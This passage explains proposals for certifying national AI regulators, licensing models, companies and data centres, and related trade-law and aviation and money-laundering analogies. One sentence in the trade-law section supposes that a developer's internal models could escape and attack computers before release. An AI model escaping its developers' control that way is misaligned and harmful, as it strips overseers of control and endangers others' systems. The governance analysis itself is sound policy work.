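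Testing a model before sale would produce direct evidence about it, but to get it, each country where the model is sold would need specialists and access to the developer. A certificate for a country could cover all its developers at once. It could also cover internal deployment, which a test before sale misses, because the home regulator can supervise a model that no customer has seen. The disadvantage is that a respected regulator can still approve something dangerous, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

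Belfield explores a third option, an International AI Agency that would monitor companies and data centres directly and might also inspect them. He models it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks whether countries divert nuclear material to weapons. He regards monitoring countries and monitoring companies as two ends of a spectrum, so an organisation could do some of both.

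Trager and colleagues doubt that the nuclear model suits AI. Under the main nuclear treaty, inspections verify the declarations of countries without nuclear weapons, but AI inspectors would have to start with the most advanced countries. The IAEA also refers violations to the UN Security Council, where rival powers can argue for months.

### Licences for models, companies and data centres

The plan leaves the content of the standards open but sketches one version, in which a certified country would issue three kinds of licence:

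- A model would need a licence if its training took more than a set number of operations, for example 10^24. The developer would describe the data, hardware and training method to the regulator in advance. The developer or an outside group would assess the risks, and the regulator would control access to the finished model.
- A company would need a licence to train models with more than a certain amount of computing. It would have to show that its security was good and that it had followed the rules in the past.
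- A data centre would need a licence above a certain size, for example 1,000 specialised chips. Its operator could not rent computing to unlicensed companies or projects, and would have to report its chip purchases and any customer that was training a frontier model.

These figures date from 2023 and are low by current standards. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is ten times as high as 10^24, and California's is 100 times as high. DeepSeek-V3, which falls below both, would have needed a licence under the plan. Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust the number as training methods improved.

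The example thresholds also leave a gap. Take a data centre with 900 H100 chips, each running at 40% of its peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second:

900 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3.6 × 10^17 operations per second

10^24 / (3.6 × 10^17) ≈ 2.8 million seconds, or 32 days

In about a month, a data centre too small to need a licence could train a model that does need one. The developer would be breaking the law, but the data centre's operator would have no duty to notice. Trager and colleagues suggest setting the licensing limit for data centres by total computing speed instead of the number of chips, and watching for companies that split a training run between several sites.

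The United States would fail this version of the standards today, because developers there don't need a licence to train or release a model.

### A country that earns a certificate and loses it

Suppose a country has one capable AI developer and a regulator with ten staff. The developer earns $300 million a year, including $240 million from customers in IAIO member countries. The process might go like this:

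1. The country passes the licensing laws. Its regulator can't assess a frontier model, so the government asks the IAIO to inspect the developer on its behalf.
2. The IAIO's inspectors examine the company's security and risk assessments and report to the regulator. They can't punish the company, so fines and suspensions remain the regulator's job.
3. The IAIO certifies the country, and the developer keeps its foreign customers and its supply of chips.
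4. A year later, the inspectors report that the company has trained a new model without the required risk assessment. The company is a large employer, and the regulator does nothing for six months.
5. The IAIO's auditors find that the regulator ignored the report, and the organisation withdraws the certificate.
6. The other members' bans take effect, and the developer starts losing $240 million a year.

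The country fails certification because its regulator did not respond to the problem the developer caused. Other AI companies in the country lose their foreign customers too, even if they followed every rule. The EU similarly banned all Tanzanian airlines because of their regulator.

Mexico took about 28 months to regain its top aviation rating. If this country took as long, its developer would lose $560 million in sales. Mexican airlines, however, could keep their existing flights to the United States during that time. A similar partial penalty for AI, such as banning only new models, would give the regulator a reason to improve without immediately destroying the industry it oversees.

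Borrowed inspectors would save a small country from building an expensive agency, and they have a precedent in aviation. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses. ICAO reported that the country had resolved a significant safety concern. The EU nevertheless kept its ban on Kyrgyz airlines until June 2026, so satisfying an international auditor doesn't guarantee quick access to a large market.

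The IAIO would also have a conflict of interest when it certified a country that used its inspectors, because it would partly be assessing its own work. The plan reduces this conflict by putting inspection and certification in separate parts of the organisation, but both would have the same governing board.

### What the plan takes from money-laundering controls

Outside transport, the closest model for judging countries is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments created to fight money laundering. It has 40 recommendations for laws and official practice. Its assessors check whether a country has adopted them and separately judge, against 11 outcomes, whether its system works in practice. The FATF can put countries with weak controls on a public "grey list" or, in the worst cases, a "black list".

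The IAIO would likewise assess results. A country with an excellent AI law but no competent inspectors would fail, even though it might satisfy article 33 of the Chicago Convention, which concerns the requirements for issuing a certificate.

According to FATF, 36% of countries formally complied with its recommendations in 2012 and 76% did in 2022. Trager and colleagues present this as a success but warn that trends in money laundering are hard to measure. The figures also don't isolate the effect of the grey list. Some governments may have changed their laws to get off it, while others may have been responding to lenders or to scandals at home. A better test would compare similar countries just above and just below the threshold for listing, and would look at convictions and seized money as well as laws.

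A listing can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. A foreign bank may delay or refuse payments from the whole country, including those of honest exporters, because checking each customer is expensive. Poorer countries are likely to find this hardest because they have fewer trained investigators and often depend on foreign banks.

A ban on AI exports would do little harm to most poor countries, because they have no frontier developer. Losing access to chips could harm them much more, because local universities and hospitals may need the same hardware as a developer. The plan offers these countries the IAIO's inspectors and help in getting safe AI, but richer members would probably have to pay for both.

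Trager and colleagues also point to aviation, where accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew several thousandfold. ICAO's standards probably helped, but so did better engines, navigation and weather forecasts.

### Products and copies that customs officers can't stop

The plan's import standard would cover any AI used in developing a product. Finding a banned car at customs is much easier than finding out whether an engineer used a model from an uncertified country to design the car's brakes.

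Trager and colleagues compare this with certified timber. A plank from a well-run forest looks like any other plank, so the Forest Stewardship Council has auditors follow it from one certified company to the next. Software companies could keep similar records, and some digital files can carry a tamper-proof note of their origin.

The ban could work for a product with a built-in model, because the manufacturer has a contract or a download to show an auditor. It would work badly for a design or a few lines of code that a model helped produce, since an engineer could paste them in without recording where they came from. Members would do better to limit the ban to models and products that run them.

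Open weights are a bigger problem because people in member countries could download them without buying anything, as they can with DeepSeek's models. There would be no sale for an import ban to block.

The plan is meant to work before the weights exist, by denying chips to uncertified countries and computing power to unlicensed companies. This could delay the largest training runs, but it would be less effective against smaller ones, which need only a few hundred chips, because that many are easier to smuggle than 100,000. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) recommends offering open-weight developers free evaluations and safety certification to bring them into the system. This might attract a company that wants business customers, but a developer that doesn't care about a certificate would have no reason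 to accept.

### Rivalry, secrets and favours

The United States and China disagree about much more than AI, but Trager and colleagues argue that governments don't need to agree on everything or all join at once. In a shorter summary, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack say a few major players might be enough to begin. The IAIO could also reserve board seats for the countries most advanced in AI, as the IAEA does for those most advanced in nuclear technology.

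The proposal optimistically called for agreement on the new regime's structure within six months of a global summit. Fifty-two governments had negotiated the Chicago Convention in about a month in 1944. Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on AI risks but did not create an IAIO.

A small group that left out the United States would have to ban the models that many of its own businesses use. One that included the United States but not China could look like an alliance for keeping Chinese companies out. China would also gain less than other countries from a certificate. Trager and colleagues expect that countries would need certification to buy advanced chips, but that exporters would still refuse some sales for geopolitical reasons.

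IAIO inspectors might pass on what they learn. Some governments are believed to have used the IAEA to discover nuclear secrets, and AI developers have methods that a rival would find just as useful. The plan therefore leaves inspection of the most advanced companies to their own governments, which would send the IAIO only the information it needed to judge their regulators. This protection is weaker for a country that borrows the IAIO's inspectors, especially if it has a developer whose methods rivals would want.

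Setting the standards may also require knowing developers' secrets. Suppose a developer finds a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computing. A model that once took 2 × 10^24 operations would now take 2 × 10^23 and would no longer need a licence. The IAIO could lower the threshold only if somebody told it about the discovery.

A government could report the size of the improvement without revealing the method. The IAEA faced a similar problem after the 1991 Gulf War, when it began to consider intelligence from member states. It had staff sign confidentiality agreements, let only a few of them see the material, and allowed governments to brief the director general privately. Trager and colleagues think such measures would help, but that leading countries would still withhold some information.

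Members might also certify their friends and fail their rivals. To limit this, the plan includes a board with experts, civil society groups and countries without leading developers. The IAIO's staff would serve limited terms, with regional quotas. Publishing the audit reports would probably help more, because outsiders could see whether two countries with the same faults got different results. Members that distrusted the results could run their own assessments, as the FAA does for foreign aviation authorities. Trager and colleagues warn, however, that this could make the IAIO's certificate less valuable.

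### Whether trade law allows the bans

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised not to discriminate unfairly between one another's products. Lawyers debate whether those promises cover AI, because no WTO agreement deals with it specifically. Trager and colleagues assume they do and argue the bans could still be legal.

WTO agreements on goods and services let governments restrict trade when necessary to protect life or health, with separate exceptions for essential security interests. The agreement on technical barriers to trade also favours national rules that follow international standards. The IAIO could supply such standards, which would make its members' bans easier to defend than a ban by one country using its own criteria.

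A restriction may still have to pass a "necessity test", which comes from WTO disputes over Korean beef and American limits on online gambling. It asks about:

- the importance of the interest the measure protects
- how much the measure contributes to its goal
- how much it restricts trade
- whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

Trager and colleagues think the bans would probably pass if they effectively reduced the risks from AI. The question about alternatives looks harder than they suggest, because a careful developer in an uncertified country could offer its model to the importing country for testing. If the model passed, banning it because of the failings of the developer's regulator would seem excessive.

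The importing country could reply that its tests don't cover the company's internal models, which could escape and attack someone's computers before any sale. This argument is strong against a frontier developer but weak against a company that sells a translation app. Members could reduce the legal risk by exempting companies that passed an individual inspection, as the EU exempts a few airlines from otherwise banned countries. But each exemption would also reduce the pressure on the home government to improve.

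### Smaller steps that one country could take

While Britain was preparing a law on frontier AI, Caputo and colleagues advised the government to rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where possible and to keep the power to prevent harm directly in an emergency. Britain could do this without an international organisation or an agreement on trade bans. If a trusted foreign regulator had already tested a model for dangerous abilities, British officials could accept the result and spend their time on other work.

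They also suggested applying the law to companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. The law could then cover a developer with no British customers, which the EU AI Act probably wouldn't do. Britain would still find it hard to collect a fine from such a developer.

Someone would have to decide which foreign assurances were credible. In autumn 2026, British officials could not have properly judged an American assurance because they had neither the US government's testing framework nor reliable early access to the models.

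The register of frontier models that Hadfield first proposed in July 2023, with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, would be even simpler. Business buyers would have to check the register, and their software might do so every time it called a model, so a suspension would take effect almost immediately. If one developer reported a dangerous ability that others hadn't tested for, the government could suspend the other developers' models while they tested for it.

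A register shows what is on the market but not whether a developer's home regulator is competent. The register could work alongside country certification. If each entry listed the developer's home country and that country's certification status, business buyers could enforce an import ban without help from customs officers. Hadfield leaves open whether a company that downloads an open model for its own use should have to check the register.

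### Scoring national oversight

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many countries are ready for arrangements like these. The conference is an organisation based in Beijing, and most of the writers came from Chinese research institutions. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who also worked on the 2023 certification plan, co-led the project.

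The researchers looked for public evidence about 24 countries: 13 with high incomes, eight with upper-middle incomes and three poorer ones. They answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether the law requires companies to report AI incidents. They used the answers to grade the country on 22 indicators, from S (the best) through A, B and C to D. Laws and institutions counted if they existed by 31 August 2026, and enforcement and other official actions counted if they dated from January 2024 or later. The researchers did not combine the grades into a national score or ranking.

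Many of the countries have standards bodies and take part in international meetings, but far fewer have practical arrangements for dealing with dangerous systems:

| Area | Countries graded S or A, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Monitoring AI risks | 16 |
| Taking part in international bodies and shared evaluation methods | 14 |
| Exchanging warnings and holding exercises across borders | 7 |
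| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 |
| Reducing risks and controlling deployment | 5 |

One indicator covers mutual recognition of certificates, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement. Fewer than 30% of the countries, or seven at most, earned an S or an A on it. To earn an A, a country must have worked with another country on an AI investigation or shared information for one, and must have issued a decision about a foreign AI provider. It must also have either a way to handle cross-border complaints or rules for admitting foreign AI services to its market.

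Mutual recognition has little effect on a country's grade. Joining an international recognition agreement counts only towards an S, so a country can get an A without recognising anyone else's certificates, and a country that joined an agreement but did nothing else would get a D. A decision about a foreign company counts whether or not the company obeys it, so Italy's order against DeepSeek would qualify.

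Public documents can show that a country has an incident hotline, but not whether anyone answers it. The researchers recorded a "no" when they found no evidence of an arrangement, so a secretive government may look less prepared than it is. To decide whether to trust a foreign regulator, officials would need to visit it, interview its staff and follow real cases from first report to final decision, as FATF and aviation assessors try to do.

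No major frontier AI law yet makes market access depend on such an assessment. The EU, California and New York place duties on developers regardless of how well their home countries supervise them. Article 39 of the EU AI Act lets the EU accept foreign testing laboratories, but it doesn't cover frontier models. American chip rules treat countries differently, mainly because of arms embargoes and smuggling risks, and a country can't get better treatment by improving its AI safety oversight. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. According to the World Internet Conference, the new organization's purposes include promoting beneficial, safe and fair AI, which is a much broader aim than having countries judge one another's regulators.
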